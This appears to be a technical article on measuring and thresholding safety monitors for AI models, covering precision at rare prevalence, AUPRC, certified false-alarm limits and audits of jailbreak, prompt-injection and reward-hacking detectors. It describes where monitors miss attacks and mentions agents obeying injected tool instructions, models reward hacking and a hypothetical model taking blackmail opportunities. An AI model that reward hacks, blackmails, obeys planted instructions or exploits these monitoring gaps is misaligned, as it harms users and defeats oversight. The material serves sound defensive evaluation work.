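Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly. On traffic, the silent detector has the higher accuracy because it misclassifies only 100 conversations in a million. Relative to the silent detector, each true alarm adds one correct decision and each false alarm removes one. A detector is therefore more accurate than the silent one only if more than half its alarms are true, and a detector that finds 95 of 100 attacks can easily raise more false alarms than true ones.

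F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. When precision is tiny, F1 is roughly twice the precision and hardly depends on sensitivity. If the detector caught all 100 harmful conversations instead of 95, F1 would rise from 0.019 to 0.020.

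High published F1 scores need the same caution, because F1 falls as the behaviour becomes rarer. Jiang and colleagues' multilingual jailbreak detector had an F1 of 98.5%, and 36% of the prompts in their dataset were jailbreaks. If the test set had the same mix, and precision and sensitivity were equal, the false-alarm rate was about 0.8%. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, F1 would be about 2% at a prevalence of one in 10,000.

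Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, doesn't change with prevalence, but it weights the two equally. In the running example, one more percentage point of sensitivity catches one more harmful conversation per day, while one more point of specificity prevents 9,999 false alarms. A detector with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity would also have a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but it would raise five times as many false alarms as the detector in the example.

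The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, whether a case is harmful and whether it raised an alarm. Its formula uses all four outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and TN and FN are the numbers of true and false negatives. When harm is rare, the result is close to the square root of the product of sensitivity and precision, so it falls as prevalence falls, though less steeply than F1.

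Calibration error measures whether the probabilities a detector gives are correct. The usual version groups cases by score, finds the gap in each group between the average predicted probability and the actual share of harmful cases, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A detector that gave every conversation a probability of 0.01%, the overall share that are harmful, would have an error of zero but would be useless for finding harm. The error can also be small when the probabilities for alarms are badly wrong. Suppose a detector gave a probability of 50% to each of the 10,094 conversations that raise an alarm, and correct probabilities to all the others. The probabilities for alarms would be about 50 times too high, but the calibration error would be only 0.005, because alarms make up 1% of traffic. Developers should calculate the error separately for the cases that raise alarms.

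Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't depend on prevalence, so a developer can measure them on a test set with an artificially large share of harmful cases. For the same reason, a detector can score well on all three and still have low precision on real traffic.

### AUPRC and its chance level

AUPRC depends on how rare the harmful cases are. To calculate it, a developer sets the threshold at the score of each harmful case in turn, works out the precision at that threshold, and averages the results.

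If the scores were random, any threshold would flag a random sample of cases, and the expected precision would equal the prevalence. The chance level of AUPRC is therefore about 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.0001 when one case in 10,000 is harmful. The chance level of AUC is 0.5 at either prevalence.

The next table shows one detector on four populations. Its scores follow the two bell curves used earlier, set d = 2.5 standard deviations apart, so its AUC is 0.96 on all four.

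| Share of cases that are harmful | Chance level | AUPRC | AUPRC divided by chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.58 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.18 | about 180 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.045 | about 450 |

Two detectors with reported AUPRCs of 0.58 and 0.18 might be equally good, because AUPRC depends on prevalence. Dividing each AUPRC by its chance level doesn't make the values comparable, because the ratio also changes with prevalence. AUPRCs can be safely compared only on the same test set, or on test sets weighted to the same prevalence. Mishra and colleagues reported AUPRCs for five safety classifiers, which can be compared with each other because all five scored the same cases.

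### A jailbreak detector measured both ways

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) report both areas for one kind of detector on two models. They gave the models requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts for testing jailbreaks, and labelled the replies using automatic rules. They then trained a logistic regression to recognise harmful replies from their wording, without using internal signals.

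| Model | AUC | AUPRC | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 0.702 | 0.180 | 16 |
| Gemma | 0.670 | 0.051 | 4, or about 2% |

With an AUPRC of 0.051, the ranking would be little help to a reviewer, because most flagged replies would be harmless at almost any threshold, even though the AUC of 0.670 suggests a weak but usable ranking.

The difference in AUPRC is weak evidence for Luo and Gowda's conclusion that detection becomes substantially harder when a model has stronger safety training, as Gemma does. If both models produced the same number of outputs, about 8% of distilgpt2's were harmful. A detector with an AUC of 0.70, whose scores for harmful and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal width, would have an AUPRC of about 0.18 at a prevalence of 8% and 0.05 at 2%. Prevalence alone could therefore explain almost the whole drop. Luo and Gowda acknowledge that apparent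 losses of performance may reflect the scarcity of harmful cases rather than a weakness in the detector.

Four harmful outputs are also too few to measure either AUC or AUPRC well. With roughly 200 outputs in total, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval for the AUC of about 0.35 to 0.88, which includes the chance value of 0.5. AUPRC is even less stable. If one of the four had scored above every other output, AUPRC would have risen from 0.05 to about 0.3, while AUC would probably have risen by less than 0.1.

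The number of replies per prompt also affects prevalence. Luo and Gowda generated up to five replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as a successful jailbreak if any of them was harmful. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, 5.9% of prompts would count as successful after three replies. Per-prompt AUPRC could then rise even if the detector had not improved, so papers should state the number of replies alongside the result.

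### The dispute over the two curves

Luo and Gowda describe the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) as particularly informative when classes are imbalanced, and cite Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), a standard reference for that view. Saito and Rehmsmeier compared ROC and precision-recall curves for the same simulated classifiers on balanced and imbalanced data. The ROC curves looked the same on both, while the precision-recall curves showed how much precision fell when positives, such as harmful cases, were rare. They argued that readers of a ROC curve could easily overestimate a classifier's performance.

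Richardson and colleagues (2024) defended the ROC curve by arguing that it should stay the same when only the class proportions change, because the detector's ability to tell the classes apart hasn't changed. AUPRC depends on both the quality of the detector and the prevalence in the test set, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, examined how each area responds to a detector's mistakes. The difference follows from the definitions. Let FPR(t) be the false-alarm rate when the threshold is t, A(t) the share of all cases that raise an alarm, and p the prevalence. The share of alarms that are false is (1 − p) × FPR(t) / A(t), and precision is one minus that. Averaging over thresholds set at the score of each harmful case gives:

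AUC = average of [1 − FPR(t)]

AUPRC = average of [1 − (1 − p) × FPR(t) / A(t)]

The formulas for AUC and AUPRC both subtract the false-alarm rate, but AUPRC first divides it by the share of cases that raise an alarm. A false alarm therefore lowers AUPRC far more when few cases raise an alarm than when many do, but it lowers AUC by the same amount either way.

In the running example, swapping two adjacent conversations can change AUPRC a million times more at the top of the ranking than further down. Suppose the highest-scoring conversation of the day is harmless and the second is harmful. Swapping them would raise the precision at that harmful case from 1/2 to 1, which would raise AUPRC by 0.005 when averaged over 100 harmful cases. Now suppose the 50th harmful conversation has 9,950 harmless ones above it, and it swaps places with the one directly above. Precision at that case would rise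 from 50/10,000 to 50/9,999, and AUPRC would rise by about 0.000000005. Either swap would raise AUC by the same amount, about 0.00000001, because each corrects the order of one pair out of roughly 100 million.

AUPRC's extra weight on the top of the list is useful when reviewers read only the highest-scoring conversations, such as the top 100 each day, because the order near the top determines which ones they read. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, AUPRC would clearly separate the three detectors in the previous section that shared an AUC of 0.96.

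In a cascade such as the one Cunningham and colleagues built, the order of the first stage's highest-scoring cases doesn't matter, because they all go to the second stage. AUPRC gives most weight to distinctions among these cases, which the second classifier will make anyway, while AUC gives most weight to false-alarm rates far above any the first stage would use. Sensitivity, measured when the first stage passes on as much traffic as the second can handle, is a better guide than either score.

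McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. Suppose a detector covers several languages, and harmful requests are far more common in English than in Swahili. If English requests get the highest scores, correcting ranking mistakes among them will raise AUPRC more than correcting the same number among lower-scoring Swahili requests. A developer who selected detectors by AUPRC could keep improving detection in English while still missing harmful requests in Swahili. Reporting sensitivity for each language would reveal the gap.

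The two areas rank detectors differently less often than the dispute might suggest. At a fixed prevalence, every point on the ROC curve corresponds to one point on the precision-recall curve. If one detector has higher sensitivity than another at every false-alarm rate, it also has higher precision at every level of sensitivity, so both its areas are larger. The rankings can differ only when the ROC curves cross.

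Saito and Rehmsmeier's point about readers stands, since 99 alarms in 100 may be false even when the AUC is 0.96. Richardson and colleagues are right that AUPRC shouldn't be used to compare results from test sets with different class balances. McDermott and colleagues' analysis undermines the general rule that AUPRC is better whenever classes are imbalanced, but there is still a good case for AUPRC when reviewers will read only the highest-scoring cases and the test set has the same prevalence of unsafe behaviour as the traffic.

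### Correcting precision for the real prevalence

A test set rarely has the same prevalence of unsafe behaviour as the traffic. A developer can still calculate what precision would be at the traffic's prevalence p by putting p into the earlier Bayes' rule formula, along with the sensitivity and false-alarm rate from the test.

Weighting the test cases makes the same correction. If a share π of the test set is harmful, each harmful case gets a weight of p/π and each control a weight of (1 − p)/(1 − π). On the balanced test set in the first table, with p = 0.0001, each harmful case has a weight of 0.0002 and each control has a weight of 1.9998. The 475 true alarms then add up to 0.095 and the 5 false alarms to 9.999, so the precision is 0.095/10.094, or 0.94%. For a whole curve, weights are more convenient than the formula, because the developer can use them to recalculate AUPRC, F1 or the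 Matthews correlation with standard software.

Many papers report precision and sensitivity but omit the false-alarm rate. It can be recovered if the paper gives the share of harmful cases in the test set:

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision

A classifier with 90% precision and 90% sensitivity on a balanced benchmark has a false-alarm rate of 10%. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, its precision would be 0.09%.

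The correction makes the precision estimate more accurate but doesn't change which conversations the detector flags. It also can't make up for a test set with too few controls to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. With five false alarms on 500 controls, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the corrected precision could be between 0.4% and 2.8%. With no false alarms, the formula would give a precision of 100%. But a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.6% would have no false alarms on 500 controls about 5% of the time, and its precision would be only 1.6%. To show with 95% confidence that precision is at least 50%, the developer would need about 32,000 controls without a single false alarm.

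Small test sets distort a corrected AUPRC even more. After weighting, each of the 500 controls stands for about 2,000 harmless conversations in a day's traffic. Precision is 100% for harmful cases that score above every control and close to zero for nearly all the rest, so the corrected AUPRC is roughly the share of harmful cases that score above the highest control. For the detector with d = 2.5, that would be about 0.30 on average, while its real AUPRC is 0.045 when one conversation in 10,000 is harmful.

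### Published detectors at lower prevalence

The table below applies the formula to several pairs of figures. The last row is hypothetical and shows the effect of a higher false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-layer probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | 98.6% | 0.1% | 50% | 9.0% |
| WildGuard (tested by Llorente-Saguer) | 99.6% | 1% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
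| Optimised probe, mean of 12 models (Llorente-Saguer) | 80% | 1% | 7.4% | 0.79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*) | 55% | 1% | 5.2% | 0.55% |
| Activation probe (same paper) | 43% | 1% | 4.1% | 0.43% |
| Hypothetical probe | 93% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 0.17% |

WildGuard's precision is about as high as it can be with a 1% false-alarm rate. The all-layer probe's false-alarm rate is a tenth of WildGuard's, and its precision is about nine times as high at a base rate of one in 10,000.

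Each row combines figures from different kinds of data. The all-layer probe's sensitivity, for example, comes from red-team attacks, while its false-alarm rate is its refusal rate on a public collection of chats, some of which may have been harmful. High-stakes conversations are probably much more common than one in 1,000, so the probe that detects them would have higher precision in its intended use than the table shows.

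Some unsafe behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it as intended, for example by copying a memorised solution. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tested three open models on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs.

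At a prevalence of 50%, the hypothetical probe in the last row would have a precision of 94%. At a prevalence of 96%, its precision would be 99.8%, but flagging every run would already give a precision of 96%. About 64% of the runs the probe left unflagged at that prevalence would contain reward hacking, so a developer who trained only on those runs would still be training mostly on cheating.

The same probe would be much less useful for searching ordinary records. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic's investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If nearly all of them were harmless, a false-alarm rate of 5.5% would produce about 26 million false alarms.

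### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that traffic differs from the test set only in the proportions of the two classes. Harmful cases must be as easy to catch in traffic as in the test, and controls must be as likely to raise false alarms.

The mix of harmless prompts in a test set often differs from the mix in deployment, which changes the false-alarm rate and precision. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected caught 91.4% of plainly worded attacks, with false-alarm rates of 0.7% on ordinary prompts and 6.7% on harmless security questions. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack and harmless security questions made up 1% of traffic, the overall false-alarm rate would be 0.76% and precision would be 1.2%. On a service for software engineers where these questions made up half of traffic, the false-alarm rate would be 3.7% and precision 0.25% at the same attack rate.

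Luo and Gowda's word-based detector would have a similar problem on a service full of tutorials. It associated harmful replies with phrases such as "start by" and "here are", and it flagged a refusal that listed sources of help. None of its 50 strongest signs of harm was an explicitly harmful word.

Changing the monitored model can alter both classes. Luo and Gowda trained their detector on one model's replies and tested it on another's. AUC was 0.95 between two sizes of Qwen but 0.52 from the smaller Qwen to Gemma. The Gemma figure is imprecise because so few of Gemma's replies were harmful, but correcting for prevalence would not make up for such a large drop.

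Probes are also weak if their test cases differ in more than the behaviour. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi report negative results for three methods meant to detect misbehaviour before a model acts. They ask whether such a signal predicts the action or only reflects the prompt, how the researchers built the contrast between classes, or what the model has done so far.

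Suppose that one agent run in 1,000 gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, and that the model takes it in a tenth of those runs, so the prevalence of blackmail is one in 10,000. A probe that responds only to the opportunity would flag 1,000 runs in a million, of which 100 would involve blackmail, so its precision would be 10%. But if all the controls in the test came from runs without the opportunity, the probe would show 100% sensitivity and no false alarms, and the formula would give a precision of 100%. Including controls in which the model had the opportunity but didn't take it would reveal the error, because the probe would flag those too.

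Attackers can also change their behaviour once a detector is in use, which lowers sensitivity. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes safety classifiers that need less computation because they reuse the main model's activations. The best of them slightly outperformed a separate classifier that would add about 25% to the computation. The tests included prompts from external red-teamers, but they had been attacking other classifiers. Anthropic advises testing with attackers who adapt to the new classifier before relying on the results.

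Even when sensitivity and the false-alarm rate carry over, the developer needs to estimate prevalence, which is often uncertain. When most alarms are false, precision is nearly proportional to prevalence. If prevalence in the running example were between 5 and 20 per 100,000, precision would be between 0.5% and 1.9%. Reporting that range is more honest than choosing one prevalence and giving precision to two decimal places.

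A single average prevalence can hide large differences within the traffic. Suppose 50 of the 100 harmful conversations came from 10,000 conversations on one product, and the other 50 came from the remaining 990,000. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate everywhere, precision would be 32% on that product and 0.5% elsewhere. Overall precision would still be 0.94%, which describes neither group. A reviewer who started with that product's alarms would find 47 or 48 of the harmful conversations in about 147 alarms.

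## Setting the alarm threshold

The people running a detector should set its threshold according to how many false alarms they can handle. To stay within that limit on real traffic, they need enough control cases, counted in the right unit and drawn from the traffic the detector will screen.

### From reviewers' time to a false-alarm rate

At five minutes per alarm, one reviewer can read 96 alarms in an eight-hour shift, so three reviewers can read nearly 300. If up to 100 of those are real, the team has time for about 200 false alarms a day. At a million conversations a day, that is a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, a fiftieth of the rate in the running example. If traffic doubled and the team stayed the same size, the false-alarm rate would have to halve.

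OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents puts an even lighter load on human reviewers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and sent reviewers about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. That is about seven a day, or at most one per 20,000 runs if there were at least 20 million runs. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's red-teaming.

A budget this small greatly reduces sensitivity. At a 0.02% false-alarm rate, the detector from the earlier sections, with an AUC of 0.96 and bell curves d = 2.5 standard deviations apart, would catch only 15% of harmful conversations. To catch more, the developer could hire more reviewers, improve the detector, or use a cascade, in which people review only the conversations that a second detector also flags.

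### A fixed budget or a price on each error

Choosing the threshold that catches the most harmful cases without exceeding a false-alarm budget is known as Neyman–Pearson classification, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The main alternative is to put a price on each kind of error and minimise the total cost. The detector then raises an alarm whenever:

P(harm) × cost of a missed case > (1 − P(harm)) × cost of a false alarm

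If missing a harmful conversation is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1%. With d = 2.5 and a prevalence of one in 10,000, it would catch 63% of harmful conversations and raise about 15,000 false alarms a day, enough work for 156 reviewers. If prevalence doubled, the best threshold on the detector's score would fall, and false alarms would rise to about 29,000 a day. This approach makes sense for a company that can expand its review team as needed, but a team of three couldn't keep up with the alarms.

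A fixed false-alarm budget also implies a limit on how many extra false alarms a company will accept to catch one more harmful conversation. At a 0.02% false-alarm rate, lowering the threshold slightly would add about 33 false alarms for each additional harmful conversation caught. If the company would be willing to read 33 harmless conversations to find one more harmful one, its budget is too low.

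In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) favour capping one error rate because weighting the two kinds of error guarantees neither rate. Their method can cap whichever error matters more. In one example, they predicted state-led mass killings from 6,365 observations, only 60 of which preceded a killing, and capped the share of killings missed. They suggest that capping this share at 20%, with 90% confidence, might be reasonable if political scientists could accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations. A 40% false-alarm rate would produce about 400,000 false alarms in a million conversations, so developers of detectors for rare behaviour usually have to cap false alarms instead.

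### How many controls a threshold needs

Keeping the false-alarm rate reliably within a 5% budget requires a threshold with a safety margin. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 controls, and set the threshold so that 5% of the controls exceeded it. In roughly half of the data sets, the true false-alarm rate was above 5%. Cross-validation did no better. The highest scores in a sample of controls are about as likely to be too low for the wider population as too high, and when they are too low, so is the threshold.

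A certified threshold includes a margin. In the simplest version, the developer scores m independent controls that played no part in training, and sets the threshold at the highest score. The true false-alarm rate can exceed the budget α only if none of the m controls came from the highest-scoring fraction α of all controls. The chance of that is (1 − α)^m. To keep it at or below δ, the developer needs:

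m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ = 0.05, which gives 95% confidence, the minimum is:

| False-alarm budget | False alarms in a million conversations | Independent controls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 200 | 14,978 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

These numbers are close to 3/α because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the same approximation the "rule of three". If something has not happened in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. So if a detector with a threshold fixed in advance raises no false alarms on 3,000 controls, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%.

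The formula applies only to the controls used to set the threshold and, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes, puts no requirement on the size of the training set. A probe trained on very little data can still stay within its false-alarm budget, but it may miss almost all unsafe behaviour.

Using the minimum number of controls makes the threshold stricter than necessary. When the threshold is the highest of 14,978 scores, the true false-alarm rate averages about 0.007%, a third of the 0.02% budget. More controls allow a lower threshold. If the developer sets it at the r-th highest of m scores, the chance of exceeding the budget is:

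Σ C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j), with j running from 0 to r − 1

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j controls out of m. The developer uses the largest r for which the sum is at most 0.05. With 85,000 controls, the threshold is the 11th-highest score, and the true rate averages 0.013%. For the detector with d = 2.5, sensitivity would typically be about 9% with the minimum number of controls and 12% with 85,000. It would be 15% if the developer knew the distribution of scores exactly.

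Reviewers need to read only the highest-scoring of these conversations. The developer can draw the sample from ordinary traffic and sort it by score. Reviewers then read from the top, setting aside any harmful conversations, until they reach the r-th harmless one. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a sample of 15,000 would contain one or two harmful conversations. Without this review, the threshold would be too high if either had the highest score.

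A weaker guarantee needs fewer controls. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares certified thresholds with thresholds that keep to the budget only on average over possible sets of controls. For a 5% budget, the average guarantee needs 19 controls instead of 59. But if the threshold were set at the highest of 19 scores, the true rate would exceed 5% about 38% of the time. A developer who uses one threshold for months relies on a single set of controls, so the stronger guarantee is usually worth collecting the extra controls for.

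### Repeated chances to raise an alarm

A detector that checks an agent after every step has a higher false-alarm rate per run than per step. If each of n harmless steps has an independent probability p of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 40% chance of raising at least one over ten steps. Even a 0.01% chance per step becomes about 5% over 500 steps, a length that long agent runs can easily reach.

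Steps in the same run are rarely independent, and their false alarms tend to cluster. The false-alarm rate per run would equal the rate per step if the alarms always occurred together, and would rise to the rate per step times the number of steps if no run had more than one. A rate of 0.01% per step over 500 steps could therefore mean a rate per run anywhere from 0.01% to 5%, and collecting more data on separate steps cannot narrow that range.

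The developer can solve this by calibrating on whole runs. They record the highest score at any step of each control run and set the threshold from these maximums. A false-alarm limit of 0.02% per run still requires 14,978 control runs, but the developer no longer has to assume anything about how steps are related. The control runs should be about as long as real ones, since doubling the length of runs could double the false-alarm rate.

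The same problem arises when a company takes action against individual users. If the false alarm rate is 0.02% per conversation, a user who has 100 harmless conversations a month has about a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm that month, assuming the conversations are independent. A company that suspends accounts after one alarm should calibrate its threshold on each user's highest score over the month.

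Schirmer and colleagues tested a single alarm threshold calibrated on whole sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved mathematics problems step by step while another model scored each step, and the monitor raised an alarm if any score crossed the threshold. The team compared this with sequential tests, which estimate how scores are distributed at each step and accumulate evidence as the solution proceeds. The sequential tests caught more of the wrong solutions, but much later than the single threshold, which flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. Early alarms matter if the purpose is to stop an agent before it does harm. One of the sequential tests also exceeded its 5% and 10% false-alarm limits on Mistral.

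The team also replaced the second model's scores with an internal signal, the lowest probability that Mistral gave to any token in the step. At a 30% false-alarm budget, the monitor caught about half of the wrong solutions with this signal and more than 90% with the second model's scores. Calibration controls false alarms but can't make a weak signal more sensitive. These budgets are far higher than the 0.02% in the example, so it is unclear which method would work better for rare harm.

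### An audit of agent monitors

Gao tested how certified thresholds perform on new cases. In his main test, described earlier, monitors predicted whether an agent would obey instructions planted in a tool result. The cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, and the agent attempted each one up to ten times.

Gao treated all the attempts at a case as one alarm unit. He scored each control by its highest-scoring attempt in which the agent didn't obey, and each harmful case by its highest-scoring attempt in which the agent did. Using 100 controls, he set the threshold at the second-highest score for a 5% budget and at the fifth-highest for a 10% budget. The test cases included 75 controls and 38 harmful cases, with 31 counted as both because the agent obeyed in some attempts but not others.

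| Monitor | Budget | False alarms on 75 controls | Harmful cases caught, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation over the request | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Mean activation over the request | 10% | 0 | 4 |
| Activation at the last token | 5% | 0 | 2 |
| Activation at the last token | 10% | 14 (18.7%) | 20 |
| Text-based monitor | 5% | 2 (2.7%) | 2 |
| Text-based monitor | 10% | 15 (20%) | 22 |
| Last token and text combined | 5% | 0 | 1 |
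| Last token and text combined | 10% | 15 (20%) | 22 |

The mean-activation monitor had the highest AUC of the group on single attempts (0.92), but it caught the fewest harmful cases at both settings and none at 5%. The other monitors caught more than half at the 10% setting, but only by raising about twice as many false alarms as intended.

The excess is unlikely to be due to chance. If the calibration and test controls came from the same distribution, the last-token monitor would have had a 0.17% chance of 14 or more false alarms. Both sets came from the same benchmark and agent, but their user tasks differed, and that seems to have been enough to break the guarantee. Real deployments will often differ more from their calibration data.

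At the 5% setting, both of the text-based monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging application Slack, where its false-alarm rate was 14%. A threshold that keeps the overall false-alarm rate within its limit can still concentrate false alarms on one group of users.

In a second test, on agents using customer-management software, a probe predicted task failure with an AUC of 0.87. Certifying a threshold for even a 10% false-alarm limit requires 29 independent controls, and the test had only 23. Gao therefore set no threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm and its false-alarm rate of zero was meaningless.

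In the other two tests, which covered high-stakes messages and refusals, one certified threshold exceeded its false-alarm budget. At the 10% setting, the text-based monitor for refusals flagged 11.8% of controls. Monitors that combined activations with text stayed within their budgets. At the same setting, they caught 74% and 78% of positive cases, with false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 9.1%. The high-stakes test had only 69 controls for calibration, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest control score, which helps explain why the false-alarm rate at that setting was only 0.7%.

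The AgentDojo test had fewer harmful cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao set in advance. It covered one small model, one layer, one kind of attack and four groups of tasks. Using ten attempts per case also affected the results. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting instead of 2 of 38. He doesn't claim that activation monitors usually fail, and four hand-picked tests couldn't show that.

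### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

A larger difference between calibration data and traffic appears in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested four detectors that read internal signals and one that measures how improbable the wording is. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacks from 12 families of published jailbreaks.

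They first set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false alarms on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users. The table shows the results for a detector called MTK. At each layer, MTK ranks 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and it flags prompts whose pattern of ranks is unusual.

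| Model | False alarms with threshold from Dolly | False alarms with threshold from ToxicChat | Attacks caught with threshold from ToxicChat | Attacks caught at the 1% setting | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57% | 13% | 0.935 |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74% | 17% | 0.962 |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 61% | 16% | 0.943 |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55% | 37% | 0.912 |

With thresholds set on Dolly, MTK raised two to five times as many false alarms as intended on real users' prompts. The small number of calibration prompts can't explain this. With 200 prompts, chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%, and thresholds set on an equally small set of ToxicChat prompts gave a lower rate. On WildChat, another collection of real users' messages, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-alarm rates above 5%.

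MTK's reference prompts also included some from Dolly, though not the same ones. Dolly prompts therefore closely resembled the reference prompts and got low scores, which made the threshold too low for other traffic. The linear probe had the same problem because the researchers trained it on the same reference prompts. Controls for setting a threshold should therefore come from both real traffic and a source not used for the training controls.

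Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated the detectors on separate ToxicChat prompts. This brought MTK's false-alarm rate close to 5% on every model. But on Llama-2 the share of attacks caught fell from 97% to 57%, because much of the detector's apparent sensitivity had come from a threshold that was too low.

At the 1% setting, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the 12 families. The best was a linear probe on Llama-3, with an AUC of 0.938.

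Results also varied widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.92 for the family that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, but it caught only 0.2% of those attacks at the 5% setting. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of the same family with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and would have caught all of them at 7.6%, which is 11 more false alarms on 500 controls. Many attacks in this family have nearly the same score, so a small error in the threshold can change the detector from catching almost all of them to catching almost none.

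The researchers tried to close the gap by replacing 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with examples of this kind of attack. After recalibration, the detection rate for this attack family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change cut the average for the other families from 47% to 10%. A developer who adds examples of a newly discovered attack should therefore reset the threshold and retest detection of every other kind of attack.

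Some small families counted as much in the average as families with 500 prompts. One had 19 prompts, so each prompt changed its detection rate by about five percentage points. Three of the 12 families used the same persuasion technique, with different models writing the prompts. The researchers also adapted some detectors to models that their designers hadn't covered, which may have weakened the detectors. The detection rates count attack prompts, many of which might not have produced anything harmful. In a manual check of 40 replies that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, only three contained information that someone could act on.

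With 500 test controls, a 1% false-alarm rate is only five false alarms, so the study could not have tested a rate as low as 0.02%. The attackers also did not adapt to the detectors, and rates measured on known cases may not hold against an adversary who changes tactics to avoid detection.

### Resetting the threshold after a change

A change in traffic can push false alarms above the planned limit even if the model and detector stay the same, for example when a new product brings in more harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues conclude that changes in the data remain a difficult problem for both probes and language-model classifiers.

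Changing a model can change the activations that a probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four tasks on two open models, then applied the same probes after updating the models. The updates were either quantisation, which stores the model's weights with less precision to save memory, or fine-tuning, which trains the model further.

AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1 to 3% of tests after quantisation, but in 43 to 54% after fine-tuning. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones were the most stable.

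The fall in AUC understated the loss of sensitivity at low false-alarm rates. For the probe that detected high-stakes conversations, the median fall in AUC across all updates was 0.014, while median sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. Sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate already allows the threshold to change with the scores, so resetting the threshold would not have recovered the loss. However, each test set had at most about 150 controls, so sensitivity at a 1% rate depended on the one or two controls with the highest scores.

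In most cases the information was still in the activations, in a slightly different form. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a transformation from the new activations back to the old ones. Applying this transformation before the original probe repaired all 111 damaged cases in a follow-up test. However, a repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, so a repaired probe could still have poor sensitivity at a 0.02% false-alarm rate.

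These results suggest a routine for any change to the model's weights, the probe, its training data or the traffic:

1. Run the stored test cases through the updated model and compare sensitivity at the budgeted false-alarm rate with the previous result. Fine-tuning calls for a full test, while quantisation may need only a quick check. If only the traffic has changed, go straight to step 3.
2. If sensitivity has fallen, try realigning the activations without labels. Retrain the probe on labelled cases only if that isn't enough.
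3. Draw new controls from current traffic, using the same alarm unit as the deployed system. Include enough of them for the budget, and have reviewers remove harmful cases from the top of the list.
4. Set a certified threshold. If there are too few controls, collect more or accept a higher false-alarm rate. Don't extrapolate from the scores available.
5. Check the threshold on traffic from a later period, with separate results for each product and language.
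6. Run the detector in the background before allowing it to block replies or stop agents.

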